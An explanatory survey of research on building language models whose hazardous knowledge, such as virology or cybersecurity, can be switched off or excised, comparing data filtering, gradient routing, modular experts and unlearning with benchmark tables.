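Fact-editing methods work from a list of statements, and nobody can write such a list for a whole capability such as virology or finding security holes. A developer who may later want to remove such a capability can instead choose, before pretraining, which parameters will hold it, and train the model so that the knowledge collects there. The model should then behave as if it had never been trained on the subject when those parameters are switched off, and the developer could leave them on for a vetted laboratory.

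### The filtered model as a standard

As with unlearning, the standard of comparison is a model trained without the relevant texts. Data filtering produces such a model by deleting those texts from the data before training. The model may still learn something about the subject from the remaining texts.

Filtering is expensive when a developer wants several versions of a model, because each version needs its own training run. It also depends on correctly identifying the texts to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents. More than half of the documents it flags are harmless, and using it as a filter discards over 8% of the training data. A less sensitive filter would discard less data, but the model would learn from more hazardous texts.

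### One expert per domain

In Monet, experts came to specialise in different subjects during training. In the earlier *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) assigned the specialties in advance. They replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. During training, a document's source determined its expert, so every token of a court opinion went through the legal expert in every layer. At test time the model can mix experts, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text well so far.

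To test removal, they switched off one expert at a time in a small model and compared the result with a model retrained without that expert's domain. The table shows perplexity on text from that domain, so a successful removal raises it to the level in the last column.

| Text | All experts on | Domain's expert off | Never trained on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
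| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight domains | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, switching off the expert closed about five-sixths of the gap with the retrained model. Some of the domain's remaining influence was probably in the attention components and the token vectors, which all domains share. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert therefore does not guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's domain.

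The design also needs a lot of text for every domain. Because only one expert per layer runs during training, each expert has to learn grammar and common knowledge separately. This worked when every domain had at least 700 million words, but a hazardous subject may make up only a tiny share of the training data.

### Routing the updates instead of the text

Training alternates between two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and blocked chosen gradients in the backward pass. For a layer with activations a, they used

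output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The function "stop" passes on a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The output therefore equals a for any mask m, and the prediction stays the same. But where m is 0, the example does not update the weights that produced the activation. When the text is about virology, a developer can set m to 1 only for a reserved group of neurons, so that most of the updates go to those neurons.

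In gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues add the reserved neurons before training, route the unwanted material to them, delete them afterwards and then briefly fine-tune the model to repair the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. When every such story was labelled, filtering them out of the training data best withstood retraining on 64 of the stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. Gradient routing also raised the error on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed.

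DEMix failed this test whenever labels were incomplete. It trained its forest expert only on the labelled forest stories and its general expert on everything else, including the unlabelled forest stories. Deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues explain the difference by an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons also activate on related unlabelled text and reduce the model's error on it. The other neurons then have less error to learn from, so they don't develop the same features.

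Suppose a model adds up the outputs of its general and reserved neurons, and the right output for an unlabelled virology passage is 10. If the reserved neurons already supply 8, the remaining error is 2. With a squared-error objective, the gradient for the general neurons is a fifth of what it would be if they had to supply all 10. In DEMix, the forest expert does not run on an unlabelled story, so the general expert is trained on the whole error and learns the subject.

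Absorption could also extend beyond the labelled words. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text. After a brief repair on general text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the increase was 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on general text. The biology figure was still 0.17 when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the calculation, so the deletion had also affected the model's predictions of other words.

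Cloud and colleagues used the same technique on a small reinforcement-learning agent, to confine an unwanted behaviour instead of a subject.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

The original mask has a side effect. It blocks the gradient at a neuron's output, so earlier layers receive no signal through that neuron either. It also leaves unprotected the matrix that reads the neuron's output. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which calculates all the gradients as usual and only then sets some of them to zero. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, and applied these rules:

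| Label of the text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The whole model runs | Reserved only |
| Confidently not biology | Reserved parameters set to zero | All others |
| Unlabelled | The whole model runs | All |

The middle rule trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved part, and the last rule makes absorption possible. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

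Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with articles labelled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter that dropped only these articles and a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each final loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

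| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its 38% penalty on those subjects is still substantial, because medicine and biology share so much that no choice of parameters can separate them completely. The filtered models gained on general knowledge because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same amount of computation. They also lost nearly as much biology as the masked model, so filtering, the simplest method, was a reasonable choice in this experiment.

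The case for masking is stronger when labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories, deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, and tried to remove the models' ability in Spanish. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the treated model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Dividing the second number by the first gives what they call leakage, here about 0.7%. Leakage for filtering is 100% by definition, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage from masking fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. These figures may understate leakage, because deleting parameters can give Spanish words artificially low probabilities, and Shilov and colleagues corrected for this only in their main results.

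They also looked for absorption directly by running unlabelled Spanish text through a model trained with correct labels. The gradients, relative to the size of the parameters, were larger in the reserved part than in the rest, which makes absorption plausible. But the rest received only slightly weaker gradients from Spanish than from English, so the size of the gradients alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked.

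The biology model also did well on a relearning test. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
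| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

RMU alters a finished model so that its internal representations of the unwanted material become useless. The RMU model recovered quickly, which suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. To recover, the masked model needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained. Part of its resistance came from being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models at the same level of general knowledge, it recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, but its loss fell faster at first, so some of the biology was easier to bring back.

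The version with biology switched on had an 85% penalty on biology even before the removal, because so few parameters had been free to learn the subject. Letting biology texts update some shared matrices and reserving more neurons cut that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after removal also fell, from 99% to 88%. A developer who wants to offer both versions has to compromise between good performance on biology in one and thorough removal in the other.

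### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, set out to produce both versions, and many others, in one training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), starts from a dense transformer. Each layer keeps its ordinary feed-forward network, the core, and gains a smaller network for each restricted subject:

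output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input and Eᵢ is the module for subject i. The switch mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The text's label sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards for each group of users, so there is no learned router. The conference abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls the modules experts and the method a gradient-routed mixture-of-experts. Unlike the experts in an MoE layer, however, a GRAM module is on or off for the whole text.

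The table gives the training rules, with the probabilities from the main experiment.

| Text in the batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | The core and, with probability 0.2, one random module | Everything that runs |
| Restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core with probability 0.5 |

In this table, "core" includes attention and everything else that the subjects share. Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off for each probability on a set of children's stories. If restricted text never updates the core, removal is cleanest, but the model learns the restricted subjects less well. If restricted text always updates the core, the model learns those subjects better than an ordinary model does but retains much more after the module is off. If random modules never run on core text, general performance drops when a module is on,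 because the module was never trained on ordinary text. If a module runs on every core batch, the core comes to rely on having one and performs badly alone.

The core learns directly from half of the virology batches, whereas a filtered model would be trained on none of them. The design does not guarantee that GRAM with its modules off matches a filtered model, so the claim that it does depends on experimental results.

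### The compute ratio

Loss is hard to interpret by itself, because the same drop in loss takes far more computation late in training than early on. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio. They record the loss of an ordinary model on each subject throughout its training and fit a curve

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the ordinary model had any particular loss. The ratio is

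compute ratio = step matching the tested model's loss / step matching the ordinary model's final loss

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology after s steps is 8 · s^(−0.1). Its loss is then 3.41 after 5,000 steps and 3.18 at the end. If GRAM with the virology module off has a loss of 3.41, its compute ratio is 5,000 / 10,000, or 0.5. Its loss is only 7% higher than the ordinary model's final loss, but its compute ratio is half what it would be if the two losses were equal.

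Much of the ordinary model's early progress on virology papers comes from learning English and general science, which a filtered model learns too, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half of the virology is gone. Even perfect filtering leaves a ratio well above zero, and the filtered model's score is the target. The ratios also can't be compared with the compute penalties for Wikipedia, because Shilov and colleagues fitted their curves to separate models of four sizes.

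Roland and colleagues report four scores. Core is the ratio on general text, retain is the ratio on restricted subjects left switched on, and forget is the ratio on those switched off. Elicited forget is the forget score after a relearning test on a small sample of the removed subject. The table gives results for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 topics as the restricted subjects.

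| Method | Core (higher is better) | Retain (higher) | Forget (lower) | Elicited forget (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM matches filtering on every score to within the margin of error. DEMix has the lowest forget score only because it learned almost nothing, so a forget score means little without the core score. This also applies to the adapters, to a lesser extent. MaxEnt trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text, but nearly all of its effect disappeared in the relearning test.

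### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The core data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens. The core data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that a high loss on virology papers would reflect their content rather than their format.

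Roland and colleagues tested five profiles, one with all four modules off and four with a single module on. Filtering needed five training runs to produce them. GRAM needed one, with at most 10% more active parameters in the feed-forward layers, and came close to filtering on all four scores. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Unlearning with MaxEnt again failed the relearning test, in which each model trained repeatedly on half a million tokens of the removed subject.

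LoRA adapters did almost as well as GRAM. A LoRA adapter is a pair of narrow matrices whose product the model adds to one of its existing weight matrices. Roland and colleagues trained a model on core data only, then froze it and trained a set of adapters for each subject, with some core text mixed in. With its adapters on, virology reached about 0.95. This method has an advantage over GRAM because restricted text never changes a shared parameter. With the adapters off, the model is exactly a filtered model, provided the labels are right.

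GRAM combined subjects better than adapters did. Its four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations. Virology scored the same with all four on as with only its own module on, even though GRAM never trained with all four on. Adapters usually interfered with one another when more than one was active. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The type of module is probably not the reason, since swapping adapters for small feed-forward networks, or the reverse, made little difference to the four scores in a smaller experiment. They also note that the small amount of restricted text suited adapters, which may fall behind when there is more to learn.

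All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. With the virology module off, the loss on a sentence about herpes rose mainly on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", and hardly at all on the grammar around them, which suggests the removal was precise. But Roland and colleagues didn't evaluate the models' answers, so the results don't show whether the model can still help someone plan an experiment. The web pages in the core data presumably also teach some biology, which neither a filter nor a module removes. Removing it would make the model worse at biology in general.

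### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only virology left on. The amount of training text grew with the model, and the restricted subjects stayed at 1% of the core data. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to those of filtering at every size, and for all three the forget score improved as models grew. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at general language, whereas a large model also learns details that only the restricted texts contain.

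The elicited forget score also improved, partly because the study always used a relearning sample of half a million tokens. Based on the study's training figures, that is about 22% of the text on one restricted subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a fixed amount of text does face this difficulty, but one who can collect more text for a larger model would recover more. The same would happen with a filtered model.

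The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because there was only one run per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters and so no estimate of random variation. GRAM's retain score at 5 billion was also unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how the software combined gradients from several small batches. In the smaller GRAM runs, updates from core text had diluted what each module learned, and the researchers had compensated by showing the model restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion they fixed the dilution but kept the extra text. A separate check at 200 million parameters supports this account, since the same fix raised the retain score from 0.75 to 1.11. Because of this change, the largest run does not continue the trend of the others.

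Commercial models also go through instruction tuning and safety training after pretraining. Roland and colleagues did not test whether either would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM has its clearest advantage over filtering and adapters when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues tested this at 400 million parameters by hiding the labels of half the training text. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as core text, whereas GRAM ran all its modules on that half and updated all the weights.

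| Method, with half the labels missing | Forget (lower is better) | Core (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Data filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Absorption would explain this result. The virology module would learn the subject from the labelled virology papers, then take over much of the learning from unlabelled ones. General damage from switching off modules that had run on half of all the text would not explain it, because the core score would then have fallen much further. Roland and colleagues proposed absorption as a hypothesis but did not test it directly.

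To achieve this, Roland and colleagues had to adjust GRAM by making the core slightly smaller and shrinking each module from 10% of the ordinary feed-forward network to 1.25%. They also spread the missing labels evenly over the data, whereas real classifiers are more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language. A module that has learned from formal papers might absorb less of such text.

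### Grouping experts without labels

GRAM and selective gradient masking work on dense models, but most large models are now MoE models. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an MoE model whose experts form groups by subject without any subject labels. They relied on documents usually staying on one subject. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts, and every token must then choose its eight experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents so that the model learns to work with groups of any size.

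Wang and colleagues balanced the load on experts over a large and varied set of documents, to keep load balancing from undoing this grouping. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. Clusters of tokens with similar routing corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics, whereas in an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture they corresponded to prepositions and definite articles.

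When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, EMO's accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, while the ordinary model's fell by more than 10. With all experts available, the two models performed similarly, although EMO was slightly worse on school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%).

This is evidence that a model can handle a subject without most of the experts. To remove a subject, a developer instead needs performance on that subject to fall when its own experts are removed, while performance on other subjects holds steady. Wang and colleagues propose switching off experts for biomedical knowledge or adult content as future work. They also tried introducing the document pools late in the training of an ordinary MoE model, but the results were weaker. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses the harder problem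 of moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts after a model is finished.

### Experts that data owners can withdraw

A publisher or hospital may want to help improve a model without handing over its data, and may want to withdraw later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo*, an MoE model, for this purpose at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Labelling the data is easy here because every owner knows which data are theirs.

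The method starts with a public 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert to every layer, initialised as a duplicate of the public feed-forward network. The owner then trains only the new expert and its row of the router on 50 billion tokens of their own data, keeping the public expert and the attention components frozen. Because all owners train against the same frozen model, their experts remain compatible even though they are never trained together.

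The router also has to work without joint training. For a token's vector x, expert i gets the score

score = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The vector rᵢ starts as the average of vectors that represent a sample of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it. The negative constant bᵢ makes each expert a little harder to select, because the only alternative during its training was the public expert, whereas the combined model also includes the other experts. The developer combines the experts by stacking their rows into one router, and can withdraw a dataset by deleting its expert and row.

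Shi and colleagues built a version with the public expert and seven others, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion parameters, but only 20 billion are active for each token because only four of the eight experts run. The table compares it with the public model and with the strongest earlier merging method, which averages the predictions of separately trained models.

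| Model | Average of 31 tasks | Mathematics | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Averaged predictions | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 51.3 | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

Keeping the data apart lowers performance somewhat. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary MoE model trained on all the pooled data scored 51.5, but this took twice as much computation as FlexOlmo. With the same amount of computation, it scored 46.3. FlexOlmo also takes a lot of computation to run relative to the knowledge it holds, since it uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as the public model.

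Its guarantee is stronger than those of DEMix and GRAM. No shared parameter learns from an owner's data, so deleting the owner's expert deletes everything the model learned from those data. Strictly, this holds only without router tuning. Tuning uses public texts, but a classifier trained on the owners' data selects them, so each owner's data slightly influence the other rows of the router.

The guarantee covers only the data an expert was trained on, so the model may still know the subject from other sources. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But the public model, whose training data excluded news articles, already scored 76.0 on news writing, so removing the expert could take away little of that ability. The guarantee is enough for a publisher that wants its articles out of the model, but a developer who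 wants to remove virology would also have to find every other source the model could learn it from.

Owners who share an expert also share traces of their data. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and tried ten times per document to get a nearly word-for-word continuation. They succeeded for 1.6% of the documents with a dense model trained on that set, 0.7% with FlexOlmo and 0.1% with a public model not trained on it. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one document can affect the weights. An owner who withdraws an expert cannot stop people who have already downloaded it from using it.

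## Moving knowledge out of a finished mixture-of-experts model

GRAM and selective gradient masking require a developer to decide before training which knowledge should be removable. In a model already trained without these methods, knowledge about viruses or hacking is spread over many experts, the attention components and any shared expert. The developer can try to destroy that knowledge inside the existing experts, or can add new experts, train the model to rely on them for hazardous subjects, and then delete them.

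### RMU and the WMDP questions

Nearly all of this work uses the test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could matter to someone planning an attack. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A public test can't contain instructions for weapons, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part or is closely related to it. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. One model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the published ones seem a fair substitute. A high score doesn't mean that a model could help carry out an attack, because that takes reasoning as well as facts.

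The same paper introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a model on hazardous and general text with the objective

L = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over general tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the token's vector at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the vector that the original model produced there. The vector u points in a random direction that stays fixed during training, and the constant c sets its length. The first term pushes the vector of every hazardous token towards the same meaningless vector, which later layers can make little use of. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the vectors for general text close to what they were.

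In Mixtral, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions (WMDP-Bio) from 74.8% to 34.0% and on the cybersecurity questions (WMDP-Cyber) from 52.0% to 30.8%. The MMLU score fell only from 68.2% to 67.1%. In a smaller dense model, RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a developer would have wanted to keep.

RMU updates only three layers, and Li and colleagues wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Simple classifiers applied to the treated models' internal vectors did little better than guessing, which is evidence against mere obfuscation. But the other layers keep their original weights and whatever those weights contributed to the answers.

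### How unlearning changes the routing

In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied RMU and three other unlearning methods to two MoE models with many small experts, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. RMU cut Qwen's WMDP score from 41.9% to 26.1%, but it also cut the model's MMLU score from 59.8% to 35.6%. Most results on the MoE models were much worse than those on two dense models.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the problem to the router. If expert A handles text about viruses, unlearning can raise the model's error on that text by changing A's weights, but it can also lower A's router score until the router selects expert C instead. C stores little knowledge about viruses, so the error rises even though A's knowledge is intact. Further training then changes C, which had nothing to unlearn, and makes it worse at its ordinary work.

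In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to train the model to predict the hazardous text badly, updating only the routers and leaving the experts' weights unchanged. Rerouting alone lowered Qwen's WMDP score to 25.3%, no better than guessing. Its MMLU score also fell, to 29.8%, so the routing had broken down for other subjects too.

Freezing the routers doesn't solve the problem, because changes to earlier experts still alter the inputs to later routers. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used for general text before and after RMU, using the overlap score from the fact-editing studies. The score was 0.43 with trainable routers and 0.57 with frozen ones, roughly equivalent to keeping five or six of the eight experts for each token.

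Unlearning does not always damage a model severely. RMU lowered Mixtral's MMLU score by only about one point, and in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* it left the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model, unchanged at 82.4%. RMU updated three layers in both cases, whereas Zhuang and colleagues let unlearning change the whole model in their first comparison, which may explain much of the difference in damage.

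### Unlearning one expert or several

SEUF (selected-expert unlearning framework) confines the changes to one expert. Zhuang and colleagues run the model on a sample of the hazardous text and calculate each expert's average gate weight. They pick the expert with the highest average in the whole model and train only that expert and its router. To keep the router from turning away from it, they add an anchor term to the objective:

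L = L(forget) + λ · L(retain) + α · ‖g − a‖²

L(forget) and L(retain) come from whichever unlearning method SEUF is combined with. The list g contains the router's outputs for all experts in the layer, and the list a has a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other expert.

RMU with SEUF lowered Qwen's WMDP score to 25.4% and left its MMLU score at 53.5%, whereas RMU alone left the MMLU score at 35.6%. Using the two together changed only 0.06% of the parameters.

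The choice of expert seems to matter less than the method implies. On Qwen, applying RMU to a randomly chosen expert left the WMDP score at 35.1%, so picking the most engaged expert helped. But on DeepSeek, the random expert gave a lower score than SEUF's choice, 27.2% against 28.6%. One expert in one layer is unlikely to have held all of a model's hazardous knowledge. More plausibly, the altered expert disrupts the residual stream for every later layer, much as RMU does in a dense model, and the knowledge in the other experts remains.

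Zhuang and colleagues found that unlearning several experts did more harm than unlearning one. With the WMDP score at about 25% in each case, DeepSeek's MMLU score was 51.0% after they changed one expert and 25.7% after they changed six in different layers. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that hazardous knowledge is spread over several experts, and that the damage comes from protecting those experts too little. General text protects an expert only when the router sends it there. If p(forget) and p(retain) are the shares of hazardous and general tokens that reach an expert, the gradient it receives is

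gradient = −p(forget) · G(forget) + λ · p(retain) · G(retain)

where each G is the average gradient from the tokens that reach the expert. Take an expert that runs for 40% of hazardous tokens and 5% of general ones. With equal average gradients and λ = 1, the pressure to forget is eight times as strong as the protection. Raising λ would help this expert but would also hold back experts that already have enough protection.

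Their method, TRACE, selects all experts that hazardous text uses unusually often and gives more weight to the general tokens that reach them. On Qwen1.5-MoE, TRACE kept the MMLU score at 58.2%, compared with 49.2% for SEUF and 59.5% for the original model. Average WMDP scores were 27.1% for TRACE and 26.1% for SEUF. Most of the benefit came from selecting the experts, since the version without the extra weighting already scored 57.3% on MMLU. The disagreement with Zhuang and colleagues may be due to the unlearning method, because they compared one expert with several using gradient ascent, which in its basic form does not protect general knowledge.

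Zhu and colleagues let all experts change and restrict the router instead. Their method, GRIP, allows a change δⱼ to the router's vector for expert j only if, for the vectors x of general text,

δⱼ · x = 0 where expert j was among those chosen

δⱼ · x ≤ margin where it was not

The margin is the gap between expert j's score and the lowest score among the selected experts. The router should therefore keep sending general text to the same experts, while the scores of unselected experts can still change. Checking every general token at every step would take too much computation, so GRIP enforces the conditions approximately, on one batch at a time. The table shows results for RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

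| Added to RMU | WMDP-Cyber (lower is better) | Retained knowledge (higher is better) | Routing similarity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 35 | 0.43 |
| Frozen router | 26 | 32 | 0.57 |
| SEUF | 25 | 58 | 0.89 |
| GRIP | 24 | 65 | 0.96 |

These conditions don't cover hazardous text, so the router can still send it to different experts. Zhu and colleagues therefore also made the treated models use their original routes for the hazardous questions. This recovered some of the lost answers, though fewer with GRIP than with SEUF or plain RMU.

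### How REX moves knowledge into new experts

All these methods leave the altered experts in the model they deliver. REX (relocating into removable experts), the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adds experts to a finished model and later deletes them. Its developers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested it on the open models Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Google's Gemma 4. Each layer of Qwen3.5 has a shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which run for each token. The settings below are for biology in Qwen3.5.

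In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference in routing frequency between hazardous and general text, along with their router vectors. Using the difference avoids copying experts that are used often for all kinds of text.

**Weakening the original experts.** REX halves the weights of the eight experts it copied from. At full strength, these experts would compete with their copies for hazardous text, but setting their weights to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

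**Separating the updates.** Training on hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. Training on general text updates only the original experts and the router, and the new experts cannot run. The original experts must process general text without the new ones, and their hazardous knowledge should fade because nothing in training maintains it. Attention and the shared expert stay frozen. These update rules resemble selective gradient masking, but here the original experts already contain the hazardous knowledge.

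**Training the router.** Two penalties teach the router to tell the kinds of text apart. The first depends on z, the average share of gate weight that goes to the new experts:

penalty = 6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text

penalty = max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

On general text, the second penalty requires every new expert to score at least 0.1 below the weakest original expert in the top eight, because a new expert can take another expert's place even with a tiny gate weight. If that original expert scores 1.0, no new expert may score above 0.9.

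**Excision and cleanup.** The developer deletes the new experts and their router vectors but keeps a copy of both. The developer then runs RMU on the remaining experts in layers 7 to 9, including the shared expert.

**Delivering two versions.** The developer puts the new experts back before fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. Approved users get the full fine-tuned model. The developer then deletes the new experts again to make the public version. Li and colleagues had already proposed giving approved users the original model and everyone else an unlearned one. REX produces both versions from one fine-tuning run.

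The separation stage takes about 270 million tokens for biology, far fewer than pretraining. "Relocation" is too strong a word for this stage. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including both for Qwen3.5, the researchers kept the new experts fixed after copying them, so hazardous text trained only the router. The new experts therefore held a copy of the knowledge, and any reduction elsewhere in the model had to come from weakening and retraining the original experts.

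The router learned to distinguish the texts. Across the three models, the new experts' share of gate weight on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, which had far less training data, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. But in the biology version of Intern-S2, the new experts still received 20% of the gate weight on general text, ten times the target.

### What excision removes

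The table follows Qwen3.5 through the procedure for biology.

| Stage | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After separation training, new experts attached | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| New experts excised | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| After the RMU cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| New experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Full version after fine-tuning | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| Public version after fine-tuning | 42.8 | 78.7 |

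To check that deleting any eight experts per layer wouldn't have the same effect, the researchers deleted eight random original experts per layer from the biology version of Intern-S2, before the cleanup. Over five trials, the WMDP-Bio score averaged 78.9%, against 79.4% with nothing deleted and 64.3% with the new experts deleted. MMLU was about 82% after either deletion. This rules out general damage as the explanation, but the control was easy to pass because the router had just learned to send most hazardous text through the new experts. A harder test would be to delete the eight experts per layer that REX copies from the original model. If that worked as well, the separation training would be unnecessary.

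Excision lowers accuracy in neighbouring subjects much more than it lowers the overall MMLU score. In the ten biology and health subjects of MMLU, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% after excision and cleanup, and Intern-S2's fell from 88.7% to 68.2%. In all other subjects, the two models lost 2.7 and 1.2 points respectively. Removing cybersecurity knowledge similarly lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy in computer science from 81.8% to 58.5%. Fine-tuning restored about a third of the loss in both cases.

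Most of this loss seems to come from excision. When the researchers applied the same cleanup to the original Intern-S2 without excision, it still scored 85.8% in biology and health. They take this as a sign that the cleanup only suppresses answers to hazardous questions, whereas excision removes the underlying subject. They may be right, but a public model that gets a third of basic biology and health questions wrong is also less useful to students and doctors.

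### How much the cleanup contributes

Excision alone leaves all the models scoring far above the 25% expected from guessing. The next table compares excision alone, the same RMU cleanup applied directly to the original model, and the two combined. All figures are WMDP scores in percent, measured before fine-tuning.

| Model and subject | Original | Excision alone | RMU alone | Excision, then RMU |
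|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

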